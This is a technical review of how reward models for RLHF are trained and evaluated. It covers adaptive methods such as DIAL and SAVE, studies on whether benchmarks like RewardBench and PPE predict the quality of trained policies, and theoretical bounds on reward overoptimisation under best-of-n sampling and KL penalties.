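DIAL was tested during reinforcement learning on harmful questions and on questions that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The policy had to answer the harmless questions and refuse the harmful ones. After each pass through 227 prompts, the policy wrote new responses and DIAL adapted the reward model to them. A larger language model determined whether each response complied or refused, which gave a true reward.

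Over three runs, the policy's true reward rose faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model, and was also higher on held-out prompts. Wu and Choudhury do not report how accurately either reward model scored the policy's responses. The adapted reward model also received more training, and there was no control in which a reward model received the same extra training without the critic. The experiment therefore supports using DIAL to train this policy, but does not show whether the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

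### A reward model that labels its own data

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, which updates the reward model while the policy trains, without new labels or old pairs. The reward model scores a group of the policy's responses to each prompt, and an added output layer predicts the average score for that prompt. Responses that score well above the prediction become positive examples, and those that score well below it become negative ones. The reward model is trained to widen the gap between the scores of positive and negative examples, and then the policy learns from the updated scores.

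SAVE's labels come from the reward model's own scores, so they contain no new information about what people want. If the model scores the page of ten causes above the short, correct answer about bread, SAVE will treat the page as the positive example and strengthen the mistake. SAVE could still help if the model is right about clear cases and learns from them to judge closer ones. For this reason, early in training it uses only responses that score far from the predicted average.

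Wang and colleagues started with an open reward model of 3 billion parameters and tested it on six fixed benchmarks:

| Training of the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference pairs | 76.4% |
| Highest-scoring against lowest-scoring response | 76.1% |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.5% |
| SAVE, with the policy training | 77.3% |

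The last three rows use responses from a policy with 4 billion parameters. Training the policy instead of freezing it gives a small gain. About two thirds of that gain comes from JudgeBench, where accuracy was 71.4 per cent with the policy training and 68.3 with it frozen. The full version of JudgeBench, which Agnihotri and Kapoor used, has only 620 items, so a single result has a standard error of about 1.8 points. With a weaker policy, SAVE's average was 76.7 per cent, and accuracy on the human votes in PPE-Preference fell from 68.4 to 67.5.

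Policies trained with SAVE improved. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the larger policy won 33.5 per cent of comparisons when trained with SAVE, against 30.2 per cent when trained with the original reward model. A fresh policy trained against the finished reward model won 33.9 per cent.

Neither the benchmarks nor the win rates measure how accurately the reward model ranks the policy's current answers. The benchmark responses come from other models, and a policy can improve for reasons other than a more accurate reward model. SAVE could also make the probabilities less reliable, since it widens the gaps between scores whether or not people's preferences are that strong.

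An answer key would allow a direct test of all three methods. The experimenter would train a policy on mathematics problems using an adapted reward model, then score every answer with the original reward model, the adapted one, and a control given the same amount of extra training without the adaptation. Comparing their log losses at each stage of the policy's training, before and after fitting an offset and a scale to each model's scores, would show whether the adaptation improved the ranking, the probabilities or neither.

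## Whether benchmark scores predict how well the trained policy turns out

Few developers have the resources to train a policy with every reward model they are considering. Developers commonly score the candidates on a benchmark of fixed response pairs instead and choose one near the top. This works only if reward models that do better on the benchmark also produce better policies.

Since 2024, several groups have tested whether benchmark scores predict policy quality, using the same basic design. They score a set of reward models on the same pairs, train a policy from the same starting point with each one, and measure how good the finished policies are. They then calculate the correlation between benchmark scores and policy scores. The Pearson correlation is 1 if one rises in a straight line with the other, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the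 other rises. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. A version that takes less compute replaces training with best-of-n sampling, so any number of reward models can score the same set of responses.

The precision of such a study depends mainly on the number of reward models. A benchmark can contain thousands of pairs, but nine reward models still give only nine points on the graph.

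Much of this work uses RewardBench (2024), which has 2,985 prompts with two responses each. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), many of the chat pairs come from two existing tests of language models, with labels that people checked by hand. The harder chat questions include adversarial examples, each coding pair has a correct program and a buggy one, and the safety pairs test whether a response refuses when it should. A reward model's score is its accuracy on these pairs.

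### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick and colleagues used human votes to evaluate the trained policies. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and collected 8,000 prompts, mostly from users of Chatbot Arena. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting policy, generated 16 responses to each prompt. For each reward model, they built a set of preference pairs, with the response it scored highest as preferred and a randomly chosen lower-ranked response as rejected.

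The researchers trained a policy on each set by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one, without sampling new responses during training. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified models.

The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the Elo scale, a 44-point lead means winning 56 per cent of the time, so the best and worst policies were fairly close. Each rating had a 95 per cent interval of about 10 points either way. The starting policy was rated 1178, and four of the nine trained policies ended slightly below it, though by less than the margin of error.

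Among these nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings of the trained policies. The best predictor was accuracy on a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77, which peaked at 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category.

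Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 language models had almost no correlation with how well the trained policy turned out. Such a ranking averages over thousands of responses, so errors on individual pairs can cancel out, but DPO learns from individual pairs, where those errors remain.

PPE also tests whether reward models score correct answers above incorrect ones, using 32 responses from the same language model to each problem. Among these tests, mathematics best predicted the trained policies' ratings, and the most predictive measure was the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. Accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings better, but it had an advantage because Chatbot Arena supplied both the benchmark's votes and the final ratings. A reward model that favoured emojis, as Chatbot Arena's visitors do, would do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the ratings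 for style, the correlations with human-vote measures fell slightly, while those with correctness did not change. Several of the researchers had also helped to build the Athene reward models, which were used to train the two highest-rated policies.

Every training response in the experiment came from the starting model, so the experiment did not test how well a reward model scores responses from a policy already trained with it. Choosing the best of 16 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the starting model. Frick and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may require different things of a reward model.

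### Similar accuracy, different policies

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) did include reinforcement learning, with a simulated judge. The researchers trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations.

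They measured a proxy's accuracy by its agreement with the gold model on RewardBench's pairs. To measure the policy, they compared the improvement from training against the proxy with the improvement from training against the gold model directly:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here *J* is a policy's average gold score. If training against the gold model raises that average by 2 points and training against the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. A negative ratio means training against the proxy made the policy worse.

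The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of considerably different quality. Wen and colleagues think best-of-n sampling is easier to predict because it is more stable and stays closer to the original policy. Their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original.

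They also tested whether a benchmark works better when its responses come from the policy's own starting model. Replacing RewardBench's responses with ones from that model lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. This is weak support for collecting responses from the starting policy. The experiment did not try responses from the trained policy, which are harder to replace.

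The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The pairs that best predicted reinforcement learning results compared a response that the gold model ranked highly with a middling one, while those that best predicted best-of-n results compared a middling response with a poor one. Reinforcement learning moves a policy further towards high-scoring responses than best-of-n sampling does, which would explain the difference.

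Differences of about 0.1 between these correlations may be noise. The correlation for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty was 0.61 in the main experiment but 0.48 in a separate comparison of KL penalties. The 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models, and swapping the gold model and the proxy doesn't change how often they agree, so there are at most 45 different accuracies.

In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, the reward models differed only in how many of their labels were wrong. In other experiments, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well when they varied the amount of training data than when they varied the size of the reward model. A correlation found for one source of error therefore may not hold for another.

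### RewardBench 2 and the policy's family

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and tested many more reward models on it. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that reward models have already trained on them. For most prompts the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Five of the six categories cover factual accuracy, instructions with exact constraints, mathematics, safety, and whether an answer stays on the question. In the sixth, Ties, several answers are equally good.

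The first test used best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model trained on demonstrations but not preferences, generated 16 responses to each question from seven existing benchmarks, and each reward model chose one. Across the reward models, the average benchmark score of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. RewardBench 2's factual accuracy category was the most predictive.

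The correlation is strong partly because the policy was weak. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, more of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference. A developer with a strong policy and easy tasks should expect a weaker correlation.

For the second test, Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with reinforcement learning. They divided these reward models into on-policy and off-policy, although the terms usually describe responses. They called a reward model on-policy if it was built from a model in the same family as the policy and trained on prompts similar to those used in reinforcement learning. Such a reward model may never have been trained on a response from the policy at its current stage of training.

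| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with flipped training labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different family or different prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The policy's average score before training was 54.1. Training with each of the nine reward models in the first row raised it by about 6 points, although the reward models' own benchmark scores varied by almost 19. The best policy, at 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine, 55.5. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 68.5, produced a policy that scored 59.8.

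Such small differences between policies are probably noise. Two of the nine reward models have the same starting model, preference data, learning rate and number of training passes, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That gap is two thirds of the range in the first row.

The last row is more worrying for anyone who picks a reward model from a leaderboard. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17, at 72.6, also had the best result in best-of-16 sampling, but the policy trained with it scored only 54.5, almost the same as before training. Another comparison separates the effect of the starting model from that of the training recipe. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same data and training settings as the two similar models above, scored 69.5 on the benchmark, against 60.0 and 58.9 for those two, but the policy trained with it scored only 56.4.

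Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pre-trained model and differ only in their later training, so a common origin was not enough to prevent the gap. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty and still found it. They also found that reward models rank responses from their own family slightly higher than other reward models do, but they did not test whether this causes the gap. They advise using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from the policy's own family, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

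Switching to another benchmark does not improve the prediction much. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. The reward models that produced poor policies scored high on all of these benchmarks.

The similar policy scores in the first row also do not show that the nine reward models are equally safe to optimise against. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each reward model over a range of settings, so a policy that improved and then got worse is scored at its peak. A developer can also pick the best checkpoint when there is a reliable test for finding it, but many tasks need a reward model because no such test exists.

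### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write an explanation before their verdict, so a tester can check both. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, illustrate why checking the explanation might matter with the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and also uses bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A reward model that prefers the first because of its bullet points gets the pair right, but a policy trained against it may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

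They took pairs from three benchmarks and had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each, or compile one from human reviews where these existed. Gemini-3-Pro then judged whether the reward model's explanation identified the same main reasons. Two reward models looked almost identical on the HelpSteer3 benchmark until this check:

| Reward model | Right verdict | Right verdict and matching reasons |
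|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% |

The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were also within a percentage point of each other in accuracy on the other two benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, and the reward rose in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy's average over eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B the policy's performance collapsed.

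Over all the reward models they used for training, ordinary accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's average score. The share of pairs with both a right verdict and matching reasons had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, however. Without it, the published scores of the other six reward models give much closer figures:

| Benchmark | Accuracy: all | Accuracy: without RRM-32B | Verdict and reasons: all | Verdict and reasons: without RRM-32B |
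|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Checking the reasons still predicts policy quality better than ordinary accuracy does on every benchmark, but ordinary accuracy no longer looks useless. The collapsed policy is only one case, though an important one because collapse is the outcome a developer most needs to avoid.

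A controlled comparison in the same work is more convincing than the correlations. Lai and colleagues trained two reward models from Qwen3-8B and two from Qwen3-14B. Within each pair, the settings were identical except that one model was rewarded for every correct verdict and the other only when its reasons matched too. The two versions differed by less than a point in accuracy on HelpSteer3, but policies trained with the second version scored higher, at 59.7 versus 57.6 for the 8B pair and 61.7 versus 59.4 for the 14B pair. There were no repeated runs, so part of the gain could be chance.

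Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so a high score may partly reflect similarity to Gemini. Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against those of human annotators, but they acknowledge that a preference can have several valid reasons. A written explanation also might not describe what determined the verdict. The method can't be applied directly to scalar reward models, which don't produce explanations.

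### What a handful of reward models can establish

If the reward models are independent and the data roughly normal, the 95 per cent interval for a Pearson correlation *r* over *n* reward models is approximately

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The correlation of 0.77 over nine reward models in PPE has a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.95. Accuracy is therefore probably related to the outcome, but the relationship could be weak or almost perfect. A correlation of 0.37 over seven reward models has an interval from −0.53 to 0.88.

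Searching for the best predictor makes the result look stronger than it is. PPE has 12 measures and 12 domains, and Frick and colleagues compared many combinations on the same nine policies. Even if 50 independent measures were unrelated to the outcome, the chance that at least one would reach a correlation of 0.77 would be roughly 30 per cent. Many of PPE's measures overlap, which lowers this risk, but confirming which measure predicts best would require a new set of reward models.

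The range of reward models can change even the sign of a correlation. The scores that Malik and colleagues published for their 17 reward models give the following Pearson correlations with RewardBench 2:

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The nine from the same family, with similar prompts | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| Those nine and the three with flipped labels | 0.93 | 0.88 |
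| Those nine and the five with a different family or prompts | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Across the 14 decent reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance was −0.72. Adding three deliberately bad reward models changed it to 0.72. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but a developer who chose the highest-scoring of the 14 would have ended up with one of the worst policies.

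A narrow range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose policy quality rises in a straight line with benchmark score, with equal scatter everywhere. If the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of its original value, a correlation of *r* becomes

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 when the spread of benchmark scores is halved and to 0.40 when it is quartered. A developer choosing among the top entries of a leaderboard faces this narrower range, so a correlation measured on a wide mixture of reward models overstates how useful the benchmark will be. Conversely, Frick and colleagues selected reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which may have weakened its correlation with how well the trained policies turned out.

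Restricting the range can weaken a positive correlation but cannot by itself make it negative. Chance could explain RewardBench's negative correlation, and so could developers having started to tune their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, and suggest such tuning as a possible cause.

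Reward models compared in the same study are also rarely independent. The 17 reward models here come from three starting models and two collections of preference data, so they probably share many errors. If they all overrate long answers, every policy trained with them will be worse in the same way, and this won't show up in the correlation.

Finally, a benchmark tends to predict best when it resembles the test used to judge the policy. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs in which both responses are good but only one suits a particular user's stated needs. They report that accuracy on these pairs predicts the results of best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning better than earlier benchmarks of personal preference do. They judged the policies by the same kind of personal criteria they used to write the pairs, which presumably helped. The benchmark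 is therefore useful to a developer who wants personalised answers, but it may predict little about a policy's performance on mathematics or safety.

### Log loss and calibration as predictors

Wen and colleagues found that, with five responses to each prompt, a reward model's expected calibration error (ECE) had a Spearman correlation of only 0.17 with the result of best-of-n sampling and 0.06 with the result of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the same responses had correlations of 0.66 and 0.67.

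This is unsurprising, because rescaling the scores changes the ECE but not which response best-of-n sampling picks. Wen and colleagues made their reward models differ by flipping training labels, which can also lower the ECE while making the ranking worse. They did not fit a temperature before measuring the ECE. Their result is a good reason not to use raw ECE to choose a reward model for training, but it doesn't apply to uses that need accurate probabilities.

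PPE includes a Brier score, but it measures predictions of which of two language models ranks higher, not which response a person will choose. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on individual votes better predicted how well the trained policy turned out. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 comes closer to testing score gaps, because a reward model does well only if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Ties scores correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores on the whole benchmark did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to none of the seven tests having a similar task.

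None of these studies reports log loss as a predictor. It would be reasonable to try it after fitting a temperature to each reward model because, unlike accuracy, log loss penalises confident mistakes most, and a policy gains most from responses that the reward model greatly overrates. Log loss would still not detect an exploit absent from the test pairs, or account for the mismatch between model families that greatly worsened results in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

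The closest evidence comes from experiments with simulated judges by Gao and colleagues and by Coste and colleagues, and it is mixed. Large differences in held-out loss weakly predicted how well the trained policy turned out, but small differences did not.

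## What theory says a low held-out error guarantees

Unlike a correlation measured on a particular set of trained reward models, a proof covers every reward model that meets its assumptions, including the worst case. The proofs below show how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes, and why the same amount of error can ruin one training run and leave another unharmed.

### How much selection can raise the error

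Let *e*(*y*) be any error that is never negative, such as the distance between a response's score and its true quality. The average error under a new policy π is a weighted average over the old policy's responses, with the same weights as in importance weighting:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[e]=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,e(y)\right]\le C\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e],\qquad C=\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

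If no response has become more than *C* times as probable, the average error cannot have grown more than *C* times.

For best-of-n sampling, *C* is at most *n*, because a response *y* can win only if at least one of the *n* draws produced it, which happens with probability at most $n\pi_0(y)$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that *y* wins when no scores tie. It is $F^n-(F-\pi_0(y))^n$, where *F* is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than *y*, and it never exceeds $n\pi_0(y)$.

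Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's responses contain a serious fault that the reward model misses. Under the bound, at most 16 per cent of the responses selected by best-of-16 sampling contain that fault. If the reward model scores every faulty response above every sound one, the actual share is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 14.9 per cent, which is close to the bound.

Held-out tests usually measure errors on pairs. If one response comes from best-of-16 sampling and the other is a random draw, the factor is still 16, and a 1 per cent error rate can rise to at most 16 per cent. If both come from best-of-16 sampling, the two factors multiply to 256, and the limit of 256 per cent is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Such pairs arise when a developer trains a policy to imitate best-of-16 winners and then uses the same reward model to score that policy's responses.

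The second case can also go badly wrong in practice. A reward model might rank every pair correctly except those where both responses are in its top-scoring tenth, which it ranks backwards. One random pair in a hundred is of this kind, so the model's accuracy on random pairs is 99 per cent. But a best-of-16 winner comes from the top tenth 81 per cent of the time, so the model misranks 8 per cent of pairs that contain one winner and one random response, and 66 per cent of pairs that contain two winners.

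The bound holds for accuracy and for the part of the log loss above the judges' entropy, since both average errors that are never negative. It fails for ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel, so a low held-out ECE guarantees nothing about a new policy, even a close one. Suppose a reward model gives response A a 75 per cent chance of being chosen in every pair, while people always choose A in half the pairs and split evenly in the rest. Its ECE is zero. If a new policy produces only the evenly split pairs, no pair becomes more than twice as common, but the ECE rises to 0.25.

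### What a KL penalty limits

Reinforcement learning has no built-in cap like *n* on the ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the original policy's. Each step changes the probabilities a little, but the changes compound. Without a constraint, the policy that maximizes the reward model's score always writes the highest-scoring response. If that response has 100 tokens and the original policy gave each one a probability of one half, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

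With a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the objective is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If all the scores lie within a range of width $w$, this policy can make a response at most $e^{w/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$. For $w = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the cap is about 22,000. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, so in general a developer can't know the cap in advance.

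The divergence itself doesn't limit the ratio, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio over responses. If training raises an exploit's frequency from one response in a million to one in a hundred, without changing the relative frequencies of the other responses, the exploit becomes 10,000 times as common but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Best-of-16 sampling can't make any response more than 16 times as common, yet its divergence can be 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the usual formula behind this figure gives an upper limit rather than the exact value. With two equally likely responses, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however many draws the developer takes.

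A small divergence does limit how common a whole group of responses can become. If the group has probability *b* under the old policy and *p* under the new one, then

$$p\log\frac{p}{b}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-b}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

At a divergence of 1.84 nats, a fault found in 1 per cent of the old responses can appear in up to 55 per cent of the new ones, compared with 15 per cent for best-of-16 sampling. One of OpenAI's final summarisation policies had a divergence of 14 nats. At that divergence, a policy could satisfy the inequality while writing only responses that the original produced once in 1.2 million draws.

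How much the average error can grow also depends on how extreme the errors are. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the change in average reward using the tails of the reward distribution under the original policy, and the same argument applies to errors. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, their average under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 1.9 at 1.84 nats and 5.3 at 14 nats. The average can grow much faster when errors are rare but enormous. If the reward model overrates the one-in-a-million exploit by 1,000 points and makes no other mistakes, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats is enough to raise its average error from 0.001 to 10.

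A different measure of drift, the χ² divergence, reacts to such cases because it averages the ratio instead of its logarithm:

$$1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi}[e]\le\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2\big)\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^2]}$$

The average ratio is about 101 for the exploit and at most 8.3 for best-of-16 sampling. The average error after best-of-16 sampling is therefore at most 2.9 times the old root-mean-square error.

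*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a training method based on χ² regularisation and proves that it resists overoptimisation when the data cover a single good policy well, even if they don't cover every policy that training might reach. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the best attainable reward depends on how well the original policy covers good responses and on the reward model's mean-squared error. Ordinary best-of-n sampling can fall short of that reward, but the paper gives a sampling method based on χ² that reaches it. Both the inequality and this result depend on the size of the reward model's errors, which log loss partly measures and pair accuracy does not measure.

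### Low error and high regret

A larger average error in the scores matters only if it leads to a worse policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues study this link between error and policy quality. They define error as the average distance between learned and true reward on the data, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls below the best policy's, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, so the worst policy has a regret of 1. They use the term error–regret mismatch for cases where a reward model with low error produces a policy with high regret.

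They prove that for any fixed error above zero, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. Their results cover tasks with many steps, but one prompt is enough to show why. Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 have a true quality of 1 and the last has a quality of 0. The reward model scores the 999 correctly but gives the bad response 1.01. Its average error is about 0.001, but the policy that maximises its score always writes the bad response and has a regret of 1.

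Fluri and colleagues show that the problem persists under a KL penalty. In the example, the penalty only increases how much the reward model must overrate the bad response for the problem to occur. The table gives the score at which the optimised policy writes the bad response 90 per cent of the time, or always if there is no penalty. The last column assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true quality as the score.

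| KL coefficient β | Score of the bad response | Average error | Held-out log loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 1.91 | 0.002 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

All three reward models misrank the same 0.2 per cent of pairs, so they have the same accuracy. Their log losses differ, and log loss rises most for the error that can overcome a strong penalty. A developer who intends to keep a strong penalty therefore has a good reason to prefer log loss to accuracy. But neither measure is much help with a small test set, which may not contain the bad response. If a tester instead compared the trained policy's answers with the old policy's, about nine pairs in ten would expose the error.

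Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possibility. For one prompt, the regret is at most the error divided by the probability of the rarest response. With 1,000 equally likely responses, an error of 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models give every possible response some probability, so they technically meet the coverage condition. But with probabilities near 10⁻³⁰, the required error is far too small to achieve or measure.

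A more practical condition is to limit the optimisation. In best-of-16 sampling, the reward model can misjudge both the response it picks and the one a perfect scorer would have picked, and selection can multiply the average error on each by at most 16. The loss compared with a perfect scorer is therefore at most 32 times the average error. In the example with an error of 0.001, this bound is 0.032 and the actual loss is 0.016.

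More data of the same kind might not remove the mismatch. Ackermann and colleagues show that a reward model of limited capacity, even when trained on unlimited comparisons from the original policy, generally has a higher loss on the new policy's responses than it needs to.

### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

The bounds so far concern the damage that errors can do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with no ranking errors can also fail, because the policy learns from it too slowly. The speed of learning depends on the reward variance, or how much the scores of the policy's own responses differ from one another.

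In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each response has its own adjustable parameter $\theta_y$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Training without a KL penalty then changes the parameter at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. Suppose there are three possible responses:

| Response | Share of the policy's answers | True quality | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
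|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adequate answer | 90% | 0 | 0.99 | −1 |
| Gibberish | One in a million | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Reward model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model 2 scores gibberish above an adequate answer, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. But the policy almost never writes gibberish, and reward model 1 scores the two common answers almost equally. The full answer's parameter rises at a rate of 0.0009 with reward model 1 and 0.18 with reward model 2, so it rises 200 times as fast with the less accurate reward model.

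Razin and colleagues prove that for any language model of the usual form, the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −⅓. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients. Dividing the scores by their spread within each group of answers would remove the difference in the example, but with real scores it would also magnify meaningless differences between nearly equal answers.

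Here, log loss on the policy's own pairs reveals a problem that accuracy does not. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, 73 per cent of them prefer the full answer to the adequate one. Both reward models rank that pair correctly, but reward model 1 has a log loss of 0.69, the same as a coin flip to two decimal places, and reward model 2 has 0.66. The tester needs the raw loss because fitting each model's temperature to these pairs would make the two models look identical.

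Which reward model is better also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. If a policy writes gibberish half the time and adequate answers otherwise, training it with reward model 1 would quickly eliminate the gibberish, while training it with reward model 2 would at first increase it.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the source of true quality. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale. The table shows four of the six:

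| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed scores raised true quality significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. After one pass over the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. With only six reward models, the 95 per cent interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98, and one of the six was built to demonstrate the effect. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced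 the largest gain in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise with it.

The two accuracy columns matter more for choosing a test. Selecting among the five fitted reward models by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs would have picked the one trained on no responses from the policy. Razin and colleagues found that when a reward model had high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses, the policy trained with it learned poorly, and its true quality tended to fall later in training.

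None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, where a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal, however close together its scores are.

### Errors that do no harm

The gibberish error in the three-response example was harmless because the policy rarely wrote gibberish. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) generalises this observation and classifies reward errors by their effect on training. Its analysis assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, a much simpler setting than real training.

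| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to write it |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A wrong score stays below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless: the response does not become more common |
| A response that the policy hardly ever writes gets a wrong score | Harmless: it barely affects the updates |
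| A common, mediocre response gets a low score | Can help: the policy does not stall on it |

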